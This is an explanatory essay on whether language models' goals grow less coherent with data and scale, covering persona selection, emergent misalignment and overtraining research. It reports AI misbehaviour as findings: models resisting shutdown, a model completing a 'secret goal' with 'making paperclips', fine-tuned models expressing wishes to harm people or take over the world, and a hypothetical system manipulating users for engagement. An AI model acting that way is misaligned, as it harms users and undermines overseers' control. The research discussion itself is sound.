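# Do language models' goals become less coherent as training data and scale grow?

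## What would it mean for a language model's goals to become less focused?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one word or part of a word at a time. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. They then run an automatic procedure that makes small changes to those numbers until the network scores better on some chosen quantity, so they do not write the model's behaviour line by line. That quantity, the training objective, is usually narrow, such as how accurately the model predicts the next word or how high a score its answers earn. The resulting behaviour is much broader. Finished systems hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks, and in doing so they act as if they favoured some outcomes over others.

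Researchers disagree about how coherent those tendencies are. A long-standing worry in AI safety is that a system will pursue a single wrong goal with great skill. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines the alternative possibility that capable systems fail erratically, without pursuing any goal. The idea goes back to a 2023 survey in which people judged more intelligent beings and machines to be less coherent.

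Goal coherence is how closely a system's behaviour fits one stable, consistent set of goals. Someone who cares about her family, her job and her garden has coherent goals if she trades them off in much the same way from week to week. Similarly, a model can have a hundred goals and still be focused. It becomes less focused when its goals conflict, change with the setting, or stop guiding its behaviour halfway through a task.

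### How developers make an assistant

Language models are trained in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. This produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Verma (2026) points out in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on the later stages of training, that a base model given a quiz question may continue with more quiz questions instead of answering it.

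Those later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training it to imitate good example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

A great deal depends on where the score comes from. For an algebra problem, a program can compare the model's answer with the known solution and return 1 or 0. For code, it can run a test. These are checkable objectives. Nobody can write such a program for a good letter of condolence. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the usual way round the problem. Raters look at two answers and pick the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices.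 The commonest design gives each answer a number r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal numbers give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The number r then serves as the reward. This objective is subjective because it depends on someone's judgement of quality. It is also relative because, as Lambert notes, the answer a rater chooses only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, even if it is incorrect.

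Many tasks have a checkable part and a judged part. One of Lambert's examples is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the letters, but a reader has to judge whether the poem is good. Developers can also score answers against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria of both kinds. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the purely checkable reward as the special case of a rubric with one criterion. A survey of such methods, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work that combines checkable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions. When a model is trained on both, it is hard to separate cleanly how each affects its goals.

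### The objective and the goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model trained to earn reward need not have reward as its goal. He gives the example of someone who goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers a reward signal in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that it will be fun to see the friends, that the pizza shop is nearby, and that the slice on the plate is there to eat. The person becomes a little more inclined to see friends, visit the shop and eat pizza. The reward signal shaped these inclinations, but none of them is a desire for the reward signal itself.

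Turner thinks reinforcement learning acts on models in a similar way, by strengthening the computations that led to a reward. He does not rule out a model that seeks reward for its own sake, much as some people plainly do, but he argues that the objective alone does not guarantee one.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the two things separate names. The intended objective is what training rewards, and the behavioural objective is what the trained system appears to pursue once conditions change. Careful design of the reward does not necessarily close the gap, since a system can pick up an unintended goal "even when the specification is correct"|

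*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) warns against conflating what a reward model scores highly with what the trained assistant values.

Good behaviour in training also doesn't settle which goal a model has, because different motives can produce the same behaviour there. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe one possible result as a "kludge", a patchwork of several motives that together earn the reward. They use "motivation" only to describe behaviour in a way that helps predict what a system will do, without claiming that it has desires. "Goal" can be used in the same way. A narrow objective is then compatible with one goal or dozens, and only evidence can show which a given model has.

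### Four claims and what would test them

The suspicion that language models are losing focus bundles together four claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Data: more training data scatters a model's goals | Of two models alike in everything but data, the one with more is less coherent | It is just as coherent, or more so |
| Judgement: subjective objectives scatter goals | Copies of one base model end up less coherent when raters supply the reward than when a program does | The copies end up alike, or the rater-trained copy is more coherent |
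| Scale: these effects grow with scale | The gaps in coherence widen from small models to large ones | The gaps stay the same or close |
| Reversal: greater capability would turn the trend round | Coherence falls among weaker models and rises again among stronger ones | Coherence keeps falling in the strongest models, or never fell |

The claim about data needs a qualification, because a developer can add data without adding variety, for example by training on ten times as many chess games. Variety might also make a model's goals more focused rather than less. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a patchwork of narrow motives does badly in situations it was not built for, so each new kind of task pushes training towards more general motives. They add that if developers use only a handful of reward types, one motive for each could be enough.

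The judgement claim is hard to test because subjective and checkable rewards usually go with different tasks. A model trained on poems differs from one trained on algebra in subject matter as well as in how its answers are scored. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same algebra answers, scored by a program for one copy and by raters for the other.

The scale claim is that size amplifies the effect of data or of subjective marking on coherence. If large models turned out less coherent than small ones whatever their data and whoever marked their answers, that would be a separate finding about size and would not support the claim.

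The main argument for the reversal claim is that a system can hardly finish a long task without holding to one goal. The claim is the hardest of the four claims to refute, because a defender can always place the turning point just beyond the best model available. A steady rise in coherence from the smallest models upward would not support it, because there would be no decline to reverse.

### Four senses of coherence

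All of these tests need a way to measure coherence, and there are at least four. We can show how they differ with a hypothetical assistant that books rail travel for a company's staff and is told to find the cheapest fare.

Preference coherence concerns choices between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent when they are complete, so that the model either ranks any two outcomes or is indifferent between them, and transitive, so that a model which prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. They present two outcomes at a time and require the model to answer "A" or "B". Since the order of the options can sway the answer, they swap it and pool the results. Then they fit a statistical model in which each outcome has an average value μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

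Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the running total under a bell curve. The better the fit, the more coherent the preferences. The rail assistant does very well here. It picks a cheap journey over a fast one, a fast one over a comfortable one, and a cheap one over a comfortable one, every time. These are stated preferences, though: they come from answers to questions and not from bookings.

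Hägele and colleagues split a model's error over repeated attempts at the same task into squared bias, which reflects a consistent mistake, and variance, which reflects scatter between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, a number between 0 and 1. The rail assistant books a different wrong train each time it errs, so its score is high. If it always forgot the same discount, and so always booked the same wrong train, its score would be near 0. Error-incoherence does not measure how much error a model makes overall. Suppose an old model has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a new one has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance. Error-incoherence has risen from 0.25 to 0.80, although the new model makes far less error. The measure also requires a right answer to compare against, which many questions about values lack.

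A third sense is the stability of a persona, the character, with its traits and goals, that a model enacts when it produces text. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same choice in different settings, such as a casual chat and a coding task, and comparing the traits and goals it shows. A context-dependent motivation, Mallen and Shlegeris's term for one that matters to the system only in some contexts, would appear as instability. The rail assistant passes this test because it is as thrifty with the chief executive as with an intern. It would fail if it began to push first-class seats whenever the traveller sounded important.

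That leaves goal-directedness, which Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They compute it as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance).

To estimate the full-ability figure, they test the model on each step of a task and calculate how well it would do if it used those skills throughout. Suppose a random choice of train costs €180 on average. The rail assistant can easily search nine booking sites when told to, and a full search would bring the average down to €100. Without that instruction, it opens only two sites, different ones each time, and pays €140 on average. It saves €40 of a possible €80, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. A weaker assistant that could open only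 two sites might also pay €140 but score 1, because that was the best it could do.

This correction for ability matters because a system that lacks the skill to achieve a goal can look indifferent to it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also raises this difficulty about judging goals from behaviour. The rail assistant has the skill, orderly preferences and a steady character, but it uses its abilities erratically and without full effort. A researcher would therefore call it highly coherent after giving it only the preference questions, but not after watching it book trains.

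### Size, data and capability

Discussions of scale often treat a model's size, the amount of data it was trained on, and its capability as one thing, because the three have tended to rise together. Size here means the number of parameters, and capability means how well the model does on tasks. Hägele and colleagues list model size, dataset size and computing power as separate quantities, and call size "an imperfect proxy for intelligence". Mazeika and colleagues write that coherence emerges with scale, but plot some of their results against capability, measured by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

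A model's size, training and ability do not always change together. Lambert gives the example of OLMoE, an open model whose average test score rose from 35 to 48 mostly through better post-training, with its size and pre-training nearly unchanged. Giving a model more computing time to reason before it answers can also improve performance without changing its weights. Through distillation, developers can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, making it more capable than its size would suggest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power at the time of use, and less from size alone.

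Comparing commercial models therefore tells us little about why some are more coherent than others. If a company's new model gives more consistent answers than its predecessor, the cause could be its larger size, more training text, the use of programs instead of raters in part of its post-training, or more time to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the public knows little about how developers build most advanced models, so outsiders usually cannot identify the cause. Open model families, released in several sizes with a shared design, allow a better comparison, but their larger models are generally also more capable, so a trend across the family could come from either size or capability. To separate these effects, researchers have to train their own models and change one thing at a time. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars,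 so most researchers can do this only with small models, and what they find may not hold for large ones.

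## Why might one narrow training objective leave a model with many goals?

Next-word prediction is a single, narrow objective, but the text a model has to predict was written by many people who wanted different things. The model has to write as the politician would to continue a campaign speech well, and it has to keep the hostile tone to continue an angry forum reply. Predicting text well therefore depends on being able to write like people with thousands of different goals.

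### Predicting text by many authors

An ideal predictor would look at the text so far, the context, and consider who might have written it. It would work out how each candidate would go on, and weight each continuation by how likely that candidate was:

P(next | context) = Σₐ P(a | context) × P(next | a, context)

Here a is an author, and the sum is over all possible authors. The formula describes the predictions a perfect model would make, though a real model doesn't contain a list of authors.

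Suppose a passage about whether to repay a mortgage early is equally likely to come from either of two newspaper columnists. The first recommends early repayment with probability 0.9, and the second with probability 0.1. The model then recommends early repayment with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the passage also includes a sentence about how well one sleeps without debts, which the first columnist is nine times as likely to write, the first columnist becomes 90% likely to be the author, and the probability of recommending early repayment rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

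Neither columnist has changed their mind. A researcher who saw only the outputs, 50% with one prompt and 82% with another, might correctly conclude that the model has no settled view on mortgages. But the difference isn't a mistake, because the model is predicting both columnists accurately.

The same arithmetic implies that a model's answers should agree more within a conversation than between conversations. Once the model has recommended X, that answer is in the context as evidence for the first columnist, whose share rises from 50% to 90%. The model then gives the same recommendation on a second, similar question with probability 0.82, compared with 0.5 in a fresh conversation. A single undecided author who tossed a coin each time would give 0.5 in both cases, so comparing the two probabilities helps distinguish a mixture of opinionated characters from one character with no opinion.

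A mixture can also fail a test of preference coherence that every author in it would pass. If three equally likely authors rank three options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The model's most frequent choices therefore form a cycle, which voting theorists call Condorcet's paradox. Accurate simulation doesn't explain every inconsistency, though. If a model changes its answer when a researcher swaps the labels A and B, a mixture of authors is a poor explanation, because the swap carries almost no information about who is writing.

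*Goals Without Authors*, an essay from LawZero, a research organisation that wants to build AI without goals, argues that models can acquire goals by imitating their training text. Some of that text expresses goals, including bad ones, so a model that learns to imitate it learns both how to pursue goals in general and particular goals to pursue. For example, most people do not want to die, and researchers have seen models resist being shut down. The experiments in the essay show that such behaviour occurs, but most of them do not show what caused it.

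### From many characters to one Assistant

Developers use post-training to keep a model from answering as a random author from the internet. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, think that a model learns in pre-training to simulate many personas, drawn from real people, fictional characters and AI systems. In their view, post-training then brings out one of these personas, the Assistant, and refines its traits, so users mostly interact with that character.

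In the formula, post-training would mainly change the weights on the authors, P(a | context), rather than what each author would write. Each training example is evidence about which author is writing. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of this view, in which post-training changes only these weights, and think it is somewhat too strong.

In *the void* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist stresses how little information the first assistants had about the character they were supposed to play. The training text didn't describe helpful AI assistants because none existed yet, so the model had to fill the gaps. This matters for coherence because wherever the developers leave the character unspecified, the context can determine what it wants.

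Some of the evidence for the persona selection model comes from unexpected side effects of training. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began to state that the United States has 38 states. The two have no logical connection, but someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century. Other evidence is that a model can repeat ideas from fiction. When researchers started the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a common goal of runaway AIs in fiction. Probably nothing in its post-training rewarded that answer.

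Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) also found evidence inside the networks. For *The Assistant Axis*, they recorded the internal activity of several models while the models played many kinds of character. The main direction of variation in that activity tracked how much a model was in its usual Assistant role. Marks and colleagues add that the same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

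Some behaviour fits this theory less neatly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it did, answered that it did not, and then apologised and reversed its answer. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant character, as someone who says no to trick questions and as someone who knows arithmetic. They may be right, but a theory is difficult to refute if it attributes human-like behaviour to the character and all other behaviour to the model portraying that character badly.

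If the theory is broadly correct, an assistant should be more focused than the base model it came from. Loosely speaking, the base model has a set of goals for each character it can play, while the assistant has only the Assistant's goals, which need not conflict any more than a person's do. It would lose focus mainly when something in the context brought out another character, as Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations can.

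The theory leaves open whether all of a system's goal-seeking belongs to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the underlying model resembles an operating system, which runs characters and has no aims itself. At the other, it has alien aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. They call an intermediate possibility a router. Suppose developers train a system to keep users engaged, and it learns to switch characters until it finds one that holds the user's attention. The whole system then pursues engagement, although none of its characters has that goal.

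Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in the user's voice, in which a coin toss would decide between a probability problem about dice (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%, so post-training had created a preference that affected text outside the Assistant's part of the conversation. The underlying model may have preferences, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues do not think the result decides between these explanations. They expect that much heavier post-training could create more goal-seeking outside any persona, but they did not notice their theory becoming a worse guide during 2025, when developers scaled up post-training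 considerably.

### Reward and evolution

A model can also acquire several goals through reinforcement learning. If reward strengthens behaviour without becoming the model's goal, as Turner argues, it is a form of selection.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI in which training rewarded a model for using metaphors about creatures while playing a nerdy character. The chatbot then mentioned goblins in conversations where they were irrelevant. This looks much more like a habit strengthened by reward than a plan to earn reward.

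To find out when a habit of this kind spreads, Zhao and colleagues trained 120 copies of two small open models, mostly on examples rather than with reward. Each copy learned one of four behaviours, such as putting the word "goblin" in every answer, under one of 15 standing instructions. Before training, they measured how far each instruction moved the model's internal activity from its default character. The further an instruction moved it, the more the new behaviour stayed confined to that instruction, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. A behaviour learned in the default character tends to spread to the others, but one learned in a more distant character can stay separate, which is one way a model can build up different habits for different settings.

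Writers on AI often compare training on a single objective with evolution. Natural selection favours only leaving descendants, yet it produced animals with many drives, including hunger, fear, curiosity and affection for their young. People crave sugar because sweetness once marked safe, energy-rich food, and they still crave it when it harms them. Many also use contraception, even though it reduces the number of descendants they leave. The comparison shows that selection on a single quantity can produce many goals.

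The analogy with evolution is less useful as a guide to what language models will be like. Evolution had to produce drives from nothing, while a language model begins by imitating people who already have them. If a model appears to want to survive, it may have copied that from us, so this is little evidence of what reward does. Evolution also works less directly, through chance mutations in genes that build a brain, which then learns for a lifetime. Training adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour and pushes all of them towards a better score, so it may leave fewer stray drives in the situations it covers. On the other hand, our ancestors could not aim at genetic fitness because they had no idea of it, whereas a language model is trained on text about reward and could make it a goal.

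Developers can also change what a training example implies, which natural selection cannot do. Marks and colleagues contrast praising a child for bullying with praising one for playing a bully in a school play. Similarly, if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, a model can learn to write it without becoming malicious in other contexts. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

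Chess and Go programs raise a harder problem for the comparison. As Marks and colleagues point out, networks with random starting weights have learned to play both games at a superhuman level without any human examples. These programs resemble evolution more closely than language models do, because they had nobody to imitate. Yet a single goal, winning, describes their behaviour very well. A narrow objective therefore can't be enough to produce many goals. Hunger and parental affection solve different problems, and a chess program has only one problem to solve. The argument for many goals needs variety in what the model imitates or in the tasks that earn it reward. (Hägele and colleagues also argue from the theory of dynamical systems that a network will not act as a single-minded optimiser by default.)

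### Narrow training and broad change

Training a model in one habit may change others, which suggests that its habits are not unrelated. In a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a chosen set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, including wishes to harm people or take over the world. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

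The rate of such answers was about 20% on eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards for their interesting results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that it was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, notes that in the original controls, neither secure code nor insecure code framed as educational made the model malicious. The second control is more informative because the code was still insecure but the apparent reason for writing it had changed.

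The persona selection model would predict this. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's program is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways, so the training raises the weight on malicious authors. The rates fit a change in weights better than a complete switch to a malicious persona. If each attempt at a question independently had a 20% chance of a malicious answer, most answers would be harmless, but ten attempts would produce at least one malicious answer 89% of the time.

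Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment at OpenAI. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, and training it on right answers did not. They also produced the effect in another model, o3-mini, by using reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers. o3-mini received only a score for its own answers, with no wrong answers to copy, and in its written reasoning it sometimes referred to itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

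They then broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into about two million features, each a recurring pattern. One was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Boosting this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, similarly boosted single features in four open models, which produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web stories about villains and domination. Because both teams changed the features directly, their results are better evidence than the behaviour alone that the misalignment works through characters learned in pre-training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the persona explanations may not generalise, because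 they rely heavily on particular training datasets.

The effect is also less dependable than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared late in training, so the researchers could avoid it by stopping early and still keep an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the coding task. The size threshold is probably specific to the insecure-code data, because a model with 14 billion parameters reached 40% misalignment in work by Edward Turner and colleagues that Wang and colleagues cite.

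Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o with only 35 steps of training on secure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that equally quick recoveries in its own experiments came largely from differences in the length of the training answers. With the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Models that change so readily are hard to describe as having a settled set of goals.

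### Do the traits hang together?

There is good evidence that one trait spreads across subjects in a regular way. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give unsafe advice in one field and measured how often they gave it in others. With p_in as the rate of unsafe answers in the training field and p_out as the rate elsewhere, the results lay close to a line:

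Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and β, the slope, measures how strongly the behaviour carries over. In an invented example, α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. If half the medical answers are unsafe, about 31% of the home repair answers will be too, and if 84% of the medical answers are unsafe, about 54% of the home repair answers will be. In the real data for that pair of subjects, one line accounted for 97% of the variation across all five models. It was less accurate at predicting models the researchers had left out of the fit.

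The link varies, however. A network processes text in a series of layers, and in 48 of 50 comparisons the slope was lower when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. A model trained on only the last layers could therefore learn to give dangerous medical advice with less effect on its advice about home repairs. Flattery, though, spread just as readily whichever layers they trained. How coherent a model's behaviour is thus depends partly on the trait and partly on the training method.

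All of that concerns a single trait across different subjects, but different traits are less tightly connected. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore objects to the usual practice of reporting one overall misalignment rate, because it hides which kind of misalignment a model has.

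In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether models that behave harmfully also describe themselves as misaligned. They trained a copy of Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, on each of six narrow datasets, then asked each copy whether it more closely resembled a well-behaved AI or a misaligned one. The copies trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the well-behaved one every time, yet over ten attempts per question they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. When researchers showed the insecure-code copy its harmful answers next to alternatives, it identified its own only 14% of the time. If training had simply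 given it a consistent misaligned persona, it should have recognised those answers. The persona selection model can accommodate both groups, but as Weckauff and colleagues observe, it doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be.

Narrow training can make a model worse at staying in character. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models play 100 different people and answer a 30-item questionnaire about morality, ten times per item, on a scale from 0 to 5. Training on insecure code lowered their measure of how repeatable the answers were by 75% on average across four model families. Training on secure code lowered it by 60%, so most of the loss did not depend on the code being insecure. Answers that varied after secure training usually moved by one point, while those that varied after insecure training often moved by two or more. GPT-4o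 gave one of the two extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. None of the four families did detectably worse on a test of general knowledge, so a general decline in ability is an unlikely explanation. The insecure-code models had changed across many subjects, as a model with tightly connected traits would, but they had also become less consistent in each character they played.

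## Does adding more varied data make a model less consistent?

New training data can add volume, variety or contradiction. If a model was trained on a million recipes from one website, another million from the same site would add volume. Tax law and Hindi poetry would add variety, and recipes that disagree with the first million about whether searing meat seals in the juices would add contradiction. A fresh copy of the web adds all three, so comparing an older model with a newer one trained on it can't separate their effects.

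Training a base model on more data of the same kind usually makes it better. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model of that name, describes tests on 54 copies that the developers saved during pre-training, after between 0.04 trillion and 4.19 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Scores rose on every test, but slowly towards the end. The last 1.7 trillion tokens added only two to three points each to the scores for general knowledge, school mathematics and common sense. These tests count right answers, so they don't show whether the model's goals became more or less consistent.

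### How one task can spoil another

The main argument that variety does harm is that tasks can interfere with each other. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a gradient, which lists how fast the model's error would rise if each weight went up slightly, and then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. When two tasks share weights, a step that reduces error on one may increase it on the other. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

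Take a model with two weights. Task A has the gradient (1, 0) and task B has the gradient (−3, 3). The program adds them to get (−2, 3) and moves the weights by 0.01 times that amount in the opposite direction. To a first approximation, the error on each task changes by −0.01 times the product of its own gradient and the sum:

- Task A: −0.01 × (1 × −2 + 0 × 3) = +0.02
- Task B: −0.01 × (−3 × −2 + 3 × 3) = −0.15

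Total error falls by 0.13, so the step is good by the program's standard, but the model is now worse at task A.

If the two gradients had been equally long, a small step would not have raised the error on either task, and the conflict would only have slowed progress. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does damage when one gradient also dominates the other and curvature is high, which means that the gradient changes quickly as the weights move. The program then overestimates the gain on the dominant task and underestimates the loss on the other. They propose removing from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example, A's gradient becomes (0.5, 0.5) and B's becomes (0, 3), and a step against their sum lowers the error on both tasks. On a set of reinforcement learning problems, this method improved performance by more than 30% in absolute terms.

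Extra capacity can also remove a conflict between tasks. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight w, and task A requires w = 1 while task B requires w = −1. The best compromise is w = 0, which is useless for both. A second weight, v, could be added to w only when the input shows signs of belonging to task B. With w = 1 and v = −2, the model then does both tasks perfectly.

This works because the input shows which task it belongs to, through cues such as Hindi script or tax vocabulary. When two documents answer the same question differently and nothing in the context distinguishes them, the best a model of any size can do is divide its probability between the answers. Making a model larger can therefore help it handle varied data, but not contradictory data. Even with varied data, the larger model may not be more coherent. The enlarged model in the example gives opposite outputs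 in the two settings, which is right if the tasks are French and Hindi but worrying if they are advising a rich customer and advising a poor one.

### Many languages in one model

Multilingual training is the best-studied case of varied data interfering with a model's performance. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) found that adding languages at first improved performance in those with little text, because the model could also learn from similar languages with more. Beyond a certain number of languages, performance fell in all of them, which the paper called the "curse of multilinguality". With more capacity, a model trained on 30 languages performed as well as one trained on seven.

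Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the cost with 774 training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the error in each language to

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text per language. The other letters are constants. They found φ = 0.11, so each added language takes up a little of the model's capacity, and ψ = −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own because it benefits from the others. By their estimate, a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without losing accuracy in any of them needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language.

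Some of the remaining harm may have little to do with variety. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) attributes the curse of multilinguality to limited capacity and to mixtures that give too much weight to languages with poor-quality text, rather than to the number of languages. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents text needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 200 would then take no more extra space than going from 10 to 20.

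These studies measure how well a model predicts or understands text, not whether its goals are consistent. A model could be equally good at French and Hindi and still recommend different things to speakers of each. If variety did affect goals the way it affects language ability, it would do little harm, and less in large models than in small ones, which is the opposite of what the scale claim predicts.

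### Longer pre-training and fragile models

Longer pre-training on the same kind of data can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training. They used the same set of conversations for every copy. The base model had improved steadily up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on tests of reasoning and question answering. Its performance was similar to that of a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

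The researchers called this catastrophic overtraining, although the loss was only 2% or 3%. They did not see it in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, which they tested up to the same 3 trillion tokens.

To find the cause, the researchers trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Early in pre-training, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity to noise grows, so more tokens still improve the model with noise added. Later, the growing sensitivity outweighs the base model's improvement, and more tokens make the model with noise added worse.

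Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express the damage from fine-tuning as roughly

½ × (distance the weights move)² × (curvature in that direction).

If fine-tuning moves two models' weights equally far, but the loss curves four times as sharply around one of them, that model forgets about four times as much. Watts and colleagues again found that sensitivity to weight changes rose with the number of tokens under standard training, but some of them also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. They also trained models to find weights where small changes do little harm. This cut forgetting by 80% in a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on code. In a billion-parameter OLMo model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, they applied the method only at the end of pre-training, and it cut forgetting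 by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, towards the end of pre-training. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, conclude that this reduction, and not the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining, though they say their evidence does not strictly prove causation. They followed SmolLM3-3B, an open model whose developers had kept the rate constant for most of pre-training, and found that the amount it forgot in fine-tuning jumped at the point where the developers began to lower the rate. The small-model runs by Springer and colleagues suggest that the length of pre-training matters too, because they all reduced the rate to zero and the longer ones still ended up more sensitive.

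Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models without reducing the learning rate. Before fine-tuning, these models scored lower than conventional ones, by 1.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 0.8 points at 8 billion. After fine-tuning, they scored higher, by 0.3 and 1.1 points respectively. A billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens also scored 0.7 points higher. These comparisons hold the number of tokens fixed, so they show that the schedule matters, but they don't show that longer training is harmless.

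Developers can also make the change between training stages more gradual. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage from overtraining when fine-tuning begins gradually or when the fine-tuning data includes some pre-training text. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) likewise found that including pre-training data significantly reduced forgetting. In both papers, more varied data helped models keep more of what they had learned.

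Repetition can do much more harm than any seen in the overtraining experiments. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), researchers trained a model on repeated solutions to reasoning problems. After a further stage of training, its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 72.0 to 11.4, while a comparison model's score fell only from 78.8 to 77.5.

These experiments all measure how much skill a model keeps after its weights are changed. They might be indirectly relevant to goals, since post-training creates the Assistant character by changing the weights. A model that is more sensitive to such changes might take on that character more fully, or lose it more easily in the next round of training, and we can't tell which from scores on reasoning tests.

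### Traces of narrow training

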